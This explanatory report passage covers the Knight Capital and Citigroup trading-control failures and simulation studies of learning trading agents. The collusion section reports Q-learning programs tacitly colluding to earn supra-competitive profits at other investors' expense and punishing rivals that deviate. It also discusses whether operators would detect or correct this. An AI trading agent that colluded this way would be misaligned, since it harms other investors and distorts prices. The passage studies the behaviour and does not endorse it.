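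The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. This code was to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag was now supposed to switch on the new code, so reusing it was safe only if every server had that code.

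SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Power Peg also had a defect that nobody knew about. It originally relied on a running count of the shares bought or sold for each customer, and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this count to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the program bought them in lots of 100, it should have stopped after the tenth lot, but without the count it would keep buying until someone intervened.

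When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, while the eighth passed flagged orders to Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received that record. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second.

By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes, though some of the loss presumably came later, as Knight got rid of the shares. Other investors were affected too. In 37 of the shares, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading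 and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about as much as the firm had lost in 70 seconds of trading. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the orders they send to exchanges.

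### Unread warnings and a failed repair

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, its system sent a group of staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to customers' orders. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. SMARS was adding unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit would have stopped SMARS almost at once. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Since the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly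 tell where the new ones came from.

Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, although staff could have disconnected it from the exchanges without first diagnosing the fault. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the program continued to trade. The new code was an obvious possible cause because it was the latest change, and they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so incoming orders now activated it there as well.

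Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow because Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

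Two UK regulators investigated Citigroup's London trading firm, Citigroup Global Markets. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on the main events.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked Citigroup to sell futures on a global share index. A trader planned to hedge part of the trade by selling $58 million of European shares. A spreadsheet tool that could have worked out the individual orders was unavailable, so at 8:54 the trader typed the sale directly into the order system. The trader entered 58 million in the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit cost about $7,684,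 so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 different stocks, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader then looked at a field that normally showed the total value. The software calculated this field by multiplying the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down, so it used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the right value, but the trader did not check them.

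At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of them concerned hard blocks, which are limits that a trader cannot override. These applied to any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and they stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other 646 warnings concerned soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader dismissed them all without scrolling through the list. At the bottom was a warning about the size of the whole sale, but because the price feed was down, it showed only a message that the system could not find the value. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion.

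The limit of $2 billion per order was far too high to catch the error. The 291 remaining orders averaged about $670 million each, while orders in the sale the trader intended would have averaged about $166,000.

Citigroup's execution system rejected another seven orders and accepted 284, worth $189 billion. Its algorithm began selling at 8:56:40 and spread the sales over the rest of the day in proportion to the usual trading volume at each time. Four automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, worth $163 billion, during the sale. One of these controls suspended an order if the share's price moved by 15 per cent. Staff had raised this threshold from 5 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it, and the control suspended only eight orders on 2 May.

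Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 per cent below its previous close. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with Citigroup's sales, but the firm was selling about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so a causal link is plausible.

The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about very large orders but escalated none of them. The desk's staff were answering clients' questions about the market's fall, and they called other trading desks and checked the newswires to find out what had caused it. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team raised the matter by e-mail at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the sale had ended.

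The trader was the first to notice the error, at 9:07, when a risk screen that should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion showed a short position of $800 million and growing rapidly. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

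### A software fault and an input error

Knight's program, SMARS, was supposed to complete each customer's order and then stop, but the defective code did not stop. Citigroup's execution algorithm, by contrast, followed its specification. It sold what the trader had entered at the scheduled pace, and the FCA found that it performed as the firm expected.

| | Knight, 1 August 2012 | Citigroup, 2 May 2022 |
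|---|---|---|
| What the firm intended | To complete 212 customer orders | To sell $58 million of shares |
| What its systems created | Millions of child orders | Sell orders worth $444 billion |
| What it traded | Over 397 million shares | $1.4 billion of shares |
| Time from first unwanted trade to last | About 45 minutes | 13 minutes 50 seconds |
| Loss | Over $460 million | $48 million |
| Average loss per minute | About $10.2 million | About $3.5 million |
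| Fines | $12 million | £61.6 million |

The two failures call for different tests. Knight could have found the defect by retesting Power Peg after moving the count in 2005. Testing Citigroup's algorithm would have found nothing wrong with it. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. Doing so could have revealed that nothing between the trader's screen and the exchange would reject an absurdly large basket.

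Citigroup's mistaken basket had an enormous nominal value, but the bank lost only about a tenth as much as Knight. Hard blocks removed more than half of the basket, automatic controls suspended most of the rest, and the algorithm was built to sell slowly. At Knight, the defective code sent orders as fast as it could, and no control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

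A year before the mistaken basket, Citigroup had a failure much more like Knight's. In January 2021 its staff switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug also disabled the control that catches duplicate orders. In May the router began sending orders for a single share at about 600 a second. An exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup stopped the router by 14:45, after 1,066,493 orders. If the rate was steady, about 650,000 of those came after the exchange noticed. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no warning because the disabled control would have triggered it.

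### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

A pre-trade limit can stop a bad order whether the cause is old code or a number in the wrong box. Firms can cap the size of a single order, its share of the day's usual trading, or the total risk the whole firm may take on. The cap on total risk matters most when a program sends many small orders. At Knight, the average trade was for about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would have let nearly all of the orders through.

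Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA concluded that one would have cancelled the entire sale.

A tight hard limit also rejects orders that the firm wants to send, which can leave it unable to hedge in a volatile market. Soft blocks, which traders can override, are a compromise, but they work only if traders read the warnings. In November 2020, another trader on the same London desk closed a warning that turned out to matter, and explained that such pop-ups appeared frequently. Internal auditors had reported three months earlier that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate. After the 2022 incident, Citigroup gave London a basket limit of $4 billion too. That is almost 70 times the sale the trader had intended that morning, so it guards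 against catastrophic errors but not ordinary ones. Citigroup also cut the hard limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

Kill switches are for orders that the limits did not stop. If a firm knows which program is at fault, it can easily shut that one down and let the others continue to trade. If it does not know, it may have to cancel everything, including orders that customers are relying on. Knight's staff did not know which program was at fault. The trader at Citigroup knew which sale to cancel but still needed several attempts to cancel it.

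### What the rules require

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker to have controls that reject orders beyond preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also reject orders that exceed reasonable limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The 2011 text does not mention a kill switch.

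Knight was therefore already subject to the rule when it failed. Its staff had assessed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied. The SEC found that the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

The European Union has more detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, short for "regulatory technical standard". The UK has kept its own version since leaving the EU. Several articles cover steps that went wrong at Knight:

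- A person whom senior management has designated must review any material change to the live trading system beforehand.
- The firm must test its algorithms in an environment separate from the live one, and they must not behave "in an unintended manner".
- Before it uses an algorithm, the firm must set limits on the price, value and number of orders and on the positions the algorithm may build up.
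- Once a year, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that works immediately and on every exchange the firm is connected to. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, describes an effective kill switch as essential to an orderly market. Separate EU rules, reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, require exchanges to have a kill switch too. Exchanges can use it at a member's request, and they must also limit how many orders each member can send per second.

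These requirements were in force in the UK when Citigroup made its mistake. A kill switch is useless until someone realises that the firm's own orders are the problem, and nobody at Citigroup realised this for ten minutes.

### The FCA's 2025 review

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, against RTS 6. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on their own servers, so an order that breached a limit could not leave their systems. The firms introduced new algorithms slowly, often with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. The FCA also found that firms' self-assessments of compliance had improved since its previous review in 2018.

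The weaknesses lay mainly in testing, documentation and staff knowledge. Like Knight in 2012, some firms had no formal written procedure for deploying new algorithms. In some cases nobody was clearly responsible for a given control, or compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. Some firms' simulations covered too few market conditions. Firms that used vendors' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some knew too little about how those algorithms had been developed.

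The finding on pre-trade controls is encouraging but limited. The FCA relied on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings, and it does not report testing the controls with mistaken orders. Knight's assessment had also been favourable. The sample was small and covered firms that trade for themselves, whereas Citigroup was dealing with a client. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA disclosed that it had asked two firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that they would meet the requirements.

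### Operational errors or loss of control

Both failures can reasonably be called operational errors. The SEC described Knight's as a "significant operational failure", and the PRA named the trader's input mistake as the immediate cause of Citigroup's. Both began with a routine slip, and the SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the events at Knight. Neither program resisted its operator, and either firm could in principle have disconnected its system at any time.

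This accounts well for how the failures began, but not for how long they lasted. Knight's staff could see from the market's opening that something was wrong, but they could not find the source, and their attempted repair activated the defective code on more servers. Unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion in an account with a $2 million limit.

Under the working definition, Knight lost control for most of the 45 minutes, even though it had the technical means to disconnect SMARS. It had a reason to stay connected, since the program handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. If managers had known that they were losing $10 million a minute and had accepted this to keep serving customers, they would have been in control, however unwise the decision. But Knight's staff did not know what was producing the trades, their main screen was inaccurate, and they had no guidance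 on when to disconnect.

The case is weaker for Citigroup. It sold only about 0.3 per cent of the mistaken basket, and the trader cancelled the rest while orders worth $24.6 billion could still trade. But for more than ten minutes nobody at the firm knew it was responsible for the sales, and stopping them took another three and a half minutes. The European index had fallen by 4 per cent well before the sales stopped. Citigroup therefore lost control briefly and regained it in time to prevent most of the possible damage, but not the damage to the market in the first five minutes.

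These events can be both operational errors and losses of control, because the first term describes their cause and the second describes the state that followed. The SEC made a similar point when it warned that, without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

### The three questions

Both firms could have foreseen the type of accident they had, though not its day or exact form. Knight knew that it had left unused code on live servers. Mistyped orders are common enough that the industry has a name for them, "fat finger" errors, and Citigroup's internal auditors had warned in August 2020 that mistaken orders might disrupt the market. Hard limits would also have given both firms a worst case to plan for. Without a firm-wide limit, Knight could not cap what a runaway program might lose, and Citigroup's limits in London applied to single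 orders but not to their total.

Knight's SMARS continued to trade after customers' orders were complete, which violated its specification, while Citigroup's execution algorithm worked as specified. The order system that passed orders to Citigroup's algorithm was less reliable. It replaced a missing price with −1 and therefore displayed a false value that looked right. This helped hide the trader's mistake but did not cause it.

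Knight detected the harm early but could not stop it in time. At Citigroup, the main delay was in detection. The trader took only three and a half minutes to find and cancel the sale after seeing the risk screen. Alerts that should have prompted this had been arriving since 8:56, but they appeared on the screens of colleagues who were trying to find out why the market was falling.

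## Trading algorithms that learn to collude in simulations

Knight and Citigroup lost money on orders they did not want, but programs that learn to trade by trial and error can make money for their operators at other investors' expense. In simulated markets, such programs have earned more than competition should allow, although nobody instructed them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

Firms that collude hold back from competing and share the extra profit. Each could earn more by cheating while the others hold back, so a cartel normally lasts only if its members punish cheats. Much of the dispute about learning programs is over whether they also punish cheating or merely fail to learn to compete.

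### How Q-learning works

The execution algorithm of May 2010 followed a fixed rule. A program based on reinforcement learning instead tries out actions and repeats those that pay. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods of this kind, uses a table with a row for each situation the program can be in (a state) and a column for each action. Each cell holds a Q-value, which estimates how much profit the action will bring now and in later periods. After each action, the program updates one cell:

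new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best next Q)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, makes later profits count for less. "Best next Q" is the highest Q-value in the row for the next state.

Suppose two shops both charged $10 yesterday, and one shop's program charges $10 again. The Q-value for this action was 1,800, the shop earns $100 today, and the highest Q-value in the next row is 1,900. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the new value is

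0.9 × 1,800 + 0.1 × (100 + 0.95 × 1,900) = 1,810.5.

A price of $9 might have earned $140 today. But if the other shop tends to respond to a cut with low prices, the best Q-value in the next row might be only 1,700. The sum in brackets is then 1,755, compared with 1,905 for staying at $10. After many such updates the program charges $10, although it contains no model of the other shop or its motives.

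The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes picks one at random, because otherwise it could not correct an estimate that was too low. In most experiments these random choices become rarer over time.

### The origin of the finding in pricing

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs with no prior information about the market set prices for competing products in a simulation. In most sessions the programs settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other responded with cuts for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Collusion weakened with more competitors but was still substantial with three or four.

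Earlier researchers had also seen learning programs reach high prices. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs restricted output, and that programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted it more. Programs of this second kind cannot punish rivals, so their high prices may have resulted from a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues therefore count high prices as collusion only when a scheme of reward and punishment supports them.

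### A simulated market with informed traders

A trader in a financial market doesn't set a price and usually can't see what a particular rival has done. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether collusion could arise there anyway. Their market trades a new short-lived asset in every period, such as an option about to expire, and has four kinds of participant:

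- Informed traders, two in the main experiments, know what the asset will be worth at the end of the period. Q-learning programs play this part.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts, for example because they need cash.
- Contrarian investors buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, without following the news.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and noise orders, but not who sent them. It sets a price that limits both its own inventory and the gap between price and value.

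Informed traders can profit by trading less because their own orders move the price against them. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than usual, and every 1,000 shares that two informed traders buy between them raise the price of all their shares by $1.

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
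| Both hold back, as in a cartel | 3,000 | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| A cheats | 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Dou and colleagues measure collusion with an index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the cartel profit:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

If each trader in the example earned $17,500, the index would be 0.75. The index also averaged 0.75 in the main experiment with little noise trading, where the programs earned about 10 per cent more than they would have under competition.

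### Punishment through prices

The programs reached these profits in two ways. When there was little noise trading and there were many contrarian investors, they learned to punish heavy trading. Each program based its orders on the last price and on the asset's previous and current values. The programs placed small orders if the last price had moved only moderately in response to the asset's value, and large orders if it had moved strongly, which usually meant that someone had traded heavily.

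This pattern develops in stages. Early on, when the programs often act at random, large orders earn the most, and both programs adopt them. But when both place large orders, neither makes much profit, so the Q-values of large orders fall. Through occasional random choices, the programs then learn that small orders earn more after a moderate price move. Once both place small orders, prices keep moving moderately, which brings back the same state and reinforces the habit.

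To check for punishment, Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more heavily for one period. It earned more in that period, but in the next both programs traded heavily and lost profit. The researchers also disturbed the price with unexpected noise orders. A tiny disturbance had no effect on average, while three larger ones of very different sizes set off similar bursts of heavy trading. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' state, the collusion index fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the programs needed the price to monitor each other in this version of the market.

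### A shared learning bias

With heavy noise trading, a program can infer little from the price about what the other program did, so punishment no longer works. Punishment also fails when contrarian investors are scarce, because the market maker then concentrates on pricing the asset accurately and informed traders have to hide their information behind small orders. The programs still earned more than under competition, because bad luck discouraged them from placing large orders.

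Suppose a program correctly estimates that a large order is worth $341,000 and a small one $340,000, including future profits. It places the large order, but noise traders happen to buy at the same time and drive up the price, so the result is $200,000 worse than expected. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate falls by $2,000 to $339,000. The program now rates the small order higher and rarely tries the large one again, so its estimate for the large order stays too low. If the result had instead been $200,000 better than expected, the estimate would have risen to $343,000, and the program would have kept placing large orders until ordinary results brought the estimate back down.

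A program therefore corrects the effects of good luck on its estimates, while the effects of bad luck tend to persist. The resulting bias is strongest against large orders, because noise affects their profits more. When both programs develop this bias, they trade cautiously and earn more. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity". When they forced one program to trade heavily in this setting, the other did not respond.

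| | Punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appeared | Little noise trading and many contrarian investors | Heavy noise trading, or few contrarian investors |
| Response to a rival's large order | Heavy trading in the next period | None |
| Effect of more noise trading on the index | Falls | Rises |
| Effect of giving later profits more weight | Index rises | Hardly any |

### The cost to other investors

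Both mechanisms made prices less accurate and the market less liquid. In the example above, the price would have to rise by $12 to be accurate. Competing traders push it up by $8 and a cartel by only $6, so anyone who relies on the price to judge the asset's value is off by $4 under competition and by $6 under the cartel.

In the main experiment with little noise, each program earned about 54 units per period, and the contrarian investors lost about 108. The programs earned about 10 per cent more than under competition, so collusion accounts for about 10 units of the contrarians' loss. The contrarians would have lost the other 98 or so anyway, because better-informed traders profit at their expense even without colluding. With heavy noise trading, noise traders bore part of the loss, and with few contrarian investors, noise traders bore nearly all of it.

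### Training time and settings

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions, and Dou and colleagues' needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second, a US trading day has 23,400 periods, so Dou and colleagues' fastest case would take more than three years and their slowest about 8,500. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) points out that millions of interactions can happen very quickly in securities trading. At 1,000 periods per second, the range would be six hours to eight and a half years. But each period in Dou and colleagues' market ends when everyone learns what the asset was worth, which doesn't happen every millisecond in real markets.

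Firms can avoid the wait by training their programs in simulated markets, and Dou and colleagues report that hedge funds often do this. One of their experiments, with 1,000 separate sessions, took at most about six hours on a large computing cluster. But a firm's simulator contains stand-ins for its rivals, not the programs those rivals will use, and programs trained together may coordinate in ways that programs trained separately do not.

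The results also depend on the settings. Dou and colleagues found collusion across a broad range of learning rates and exploration speeds, but only where these let the programs learn well. The collusion index generally fell as they raised the number of informed traders to nine. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), which models 100 traders, notes that most earlier studies of financial markets had fewer than ten and often only two to four. A simulation with two programs is a reasonable model of a market that two firms dominate, but it is less informative about a busy stock exchange.

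### Collusion or incomplete learning

High profits alone don't prove that trading programs are colluding. So in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied simulated markets partway through a run, forced one program in the copy to cheat for one period, and compared its rival's next moves with those in the original. Because both versions used the same random draws, they could attribute nearly all of the difference to the cheating.

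In the pricing market, the test confirmed Calvano and colleagues' result. One period after a Q-learning program cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much, which made cheating unprofitable. In Tran and Yu's main trading market, Q-learning programs went most of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour, but a program that cheated drew no response and gained 23 per cent of a period's competitive profit. Programs that ignored the future held back even more. With less noise, cheating drew a response, but it was too weak to make cheating unprofitable. Tran and Yu attribute the caution in the main market to the learning bias.

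These findings do not contradict Dou and colleagues, who predict that punishment fails without contrarian investors. Tran and Yu describe their trading market as having none. The two studies differ more over what counts as collusion. Dou and colleagues include both mechanisms, because both raise profits at others' expense, while Tran and Yu require enforcement. The distinction makes little difference to an investor who trades at an inaccurate price, but it matters a good deal to an operator, because a firm can profit from correcting a learning bias on its own but loses money if it deviates from collusion enforced by punishment.

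The bias may also be easier to remove. It disappeared in Tran and Yu's experiments when the programs updated their estimates for every action, including those they had not taken. This requires a way to work out what the other actions would have earned. Calvano and colleagues expected firms to discard programs that fail badly at maximising profit, but a firm may not notice the failure if its program already earns more than expected.

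Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning. In one trading market, two copies of a model earned about 15 per cent more than they would have under competition, roughly as much as a cartel would earn. But each copy had only learned to read the asset's value in its instructions and order that number of units, and it did the same when it traded alone. According to their formula, the same rule would trade more aggressively than competitive traders in a market with half as much noise.

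In the pricing market, what a language model learned depended on its training partner. Models that trained against a program that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but not to punish price cuts. Some models that trained against a program that undercut them learned to match its cuts. Both kinds of model could earn cartel profits when they later played against their own copies, but only those trained against the undercutting program could defend those profits, and only in four of nine training runs. Tran and Yu's results are a good reason to be wary of claims of collusion that rest on profits alone.

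In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion," asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. He has a point about ordinary usage, and competition law also focuses on agreements. His objection concerns the name and possibly the legal remedy, but other investors lose the same amount whether or not anyone agreed.

### Evidence from real markets

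The best-known field study, by Stephanie Assad and co-authors, examined German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Among apparent adopters, profit margins rose at stations with nearby competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. This pattern fits reduced competition better than improved efficiency, which should also have helped a lone adopter. It does not show whether the software had learned to punish price cuts.

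None of the trading studies described here offers comparable evidence from a live market. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, summarises an article on capital markets that noted the lack of empirical evidence but described such collusion as feasible in future. Human traders have colluded in live markets. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange avoided quoting many shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. That pattern was visible in the quotes, whereas a program that trades a little less on good information leaves no such trace, because outsiders do not know what information it had.

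Real trading systems also differ from the simulated ones. Dou and colleagues' programs choose among 15 order sizes for one asset, and the researchers describe their work as a proof of concept. Their paper had not passed peer review when it appeared as a working paper in July 2025, and they list it as under revision for the *American Economic Review*. An execution algorithm has a fixed quantity to sell and a deadline. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), a study of such programs, explains that both affect how much a program gains by breaking a joint pattern and how much a rival's reaction can hurt it. Near the deadline, for instance, a rival has little time left to punish the program.

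The gap between simulations and real markets may be narrowing. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning and that leading hedge funds increasingly use AI to trade. For now, the simulations show that collusive profits can arise without an agreement, but they do not show that this has happened on any exchange.

### An outcome that no operator chose

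Two trading firms whose programs learned to collude would not have chosen that outcome, but each could switch off or retrain its own program. Unlike the trading firms in the crash of May 2010, either could also end the collusion alone. If punishment sustains the profits, a firm that starts trading competitively provokes its rival to trade heavily, and the collusion collapses. In the example above, this would cost the firm $2,000 per period. If a learning bias sustains the profits instead, a firm that corrects its own program immediately earns more and also makes the price more accurate.

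The case for calling this loss of control depends on the firm failing to detect the fault, and unusually good profits give it little reason to look. The firm could still test for it in two ways. It can run a copy of its program on a strong price move and check whether the program responds with larger orders. It can also place somewhat larger orders than the program proposes, on randomly chosen occasions, and compare the profits. Neither test requires access to a rival's code, but the second may take many trades when prices are noisy, which is also when the bias tends to appear.

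A firm that could run these tests but doesn't has failed to check its programs rather than lost control of them, and it benefits from not checking. "Loss of control" would fit only if the tests could not reveal the problem before other investors had suffered most of the harm. The simulated harm is modest in each period and continues for as long as the programs run, so an operator would usually have time to prevent most of it.

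Regulators have a harder task because they can't retrain firms' programs. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the memory or complexity of trading programs might prevent punishment but make the learning bias worse. Requiring firms to test how their programs respond to a rival's large orders would avoid that problem, but the tests would detect only punishment.

### The three questions

An operator can now foresee that learning programs might end up earning collusive profits, and it can simulate which mechanism is more likely at a given level of noise. It can't predict with much confidence how large the effect would be in a real market, because that depends on which programs its rivals use and how they trained them.

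The programs followed their specification, which was to learn from experience how to maximise their own profit. Punishing a rival served that goal, but the learning bias made programs pass up trades that would have earned them more. The bias is therefore close to a model error, though an unusual one, because the firms profit when all their programs share it.

An operator could detect either mechanism with suitable tests and retrain its program in time to prevent most of the harm, so the simulated outcome, though an interaction failure, is not normally a loss of control under the working definition. However, the operator lacks a reason to act, because other investors bear the losses and, where the collusion relies on punishment, a firm that starts to compete gives up part of its own profit.

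## Language models as traders in simulated markets

The Q-learning programs that learned to collude started with no knowledge of markets and needed millions of periods of practice. A language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to respond to written requests, can trade from the first round. It reads a description of the market, along with recent prices and news, and writes an order. Developers call a language model an *agent* when it acts through other software, for example by sending these orders.

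In 2010 each trading firm had its own programs and settings, but if firms rent the same few language models, their agents may misjudge a situation in the same way at the same time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk in three experiments and argues that a model can improve on every individual test and still make the market less stable.

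### The two parts of a trade

Ross and colleagues split each trade into a part that corrects mispricing and a remainder:

trade = λ × (true value − price) + remainder.

Here λ is the average number of shares a trader buys for each dollar the asset is underpriced. If an asset worth $120 is priced at $100 and a trader's λ is 1.25, the correcting part of its trade is 25 shares. If the trader buys 31 shares, the remainder is 6.

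The trader may have bought those six extra shares because the price was rising, an analyst had commented or it had spare cash. Buying them is not necessarily a mistake, since following a trend can be sensible on average and still be wrong on a given day. The effect on the price depends on what the other traders do. If another trader buys six too few, the two cancel out, but if every trader buys six too many, the price moves away from the asset's value.

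### The variance that remains in a crowd

Let σ² be the variance of one trader's remainder, and ρ the average correlation between the remainders of two traders. A ρ of 0 means that they are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 that they always move together. Adding up the remainders of N traders gives N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by N² gives the variance of the average remainder:

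(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the number of traders, N, grows, but the second does not contain N, so adding traders cannot bring the total below the second term.

In their first experiment, Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. For ten such traders, the variance is 0.011/10 + 0.010 = 0.0111. For ten independent traders it would be 0.021/10 = 0.0021, less than a fifth as much.

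| Number of traders | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

By this measure, even a thousand of these models average out their quirks only about as well as two independent traders.

The researchers checked the formula by drawing random groups of two to eight models, with repeats allowed, and found that the variance closely followed the predicted curve. This is modest confirmation, because the groups were drawn from the same models used to estimate the floor, so the check can't show whether other models would be as similar.

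### Capability and correlation

In the first experiment, seven language models each responded to 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario, removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Ross and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, and by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Neither measure tests trading. When each was combined with whether the two models shared a vendor, the exam scores explained 58 per cent of the variation in correlation between pairs, and the ratings explained 47.5 per cent. The researchers put the chance of a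 relationship this strong arising by luck at about one in a thousand or less.

That figure overstates the certainty of the result, because 21 pairs of seven models are not 21 independent observations. Each model belongs to six pairs, so one unusual model shifts six results. Weaker models also tend to answer more erratically, which lowers their correlation with every other model. Averaging five answers reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so some of the increase may only reflect that better models are more consistent.

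The remainder also includes all responses to trends and analysts' views, including sensible ones, so two good human analysts who read the same report would show some correlation too.

A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean a higher floor, because the floor is the correlation (ρ) times the variance (σ²). Suppose weak models have a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.2, while strong models have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.6. The floor is 0.008 for the weak models and 0.006 for the strong ones, so the strong models would be safer as a group even though they are more similar. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both quantities, but they report a single floor for the whole panel, so they have better evidence that stronger models act more alike than that stronger models add more risk.

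They also found no significant effect of a shared vendor, and concluded that using models from more vendors would not address the main cause of the correlation. The study has too little data to support that conclusion. The text gives the number of models as seven, but an appendix lists eight, two from each of four vendors. Whichever seven were used, only three of the 21 pairs could have shared a vendor.

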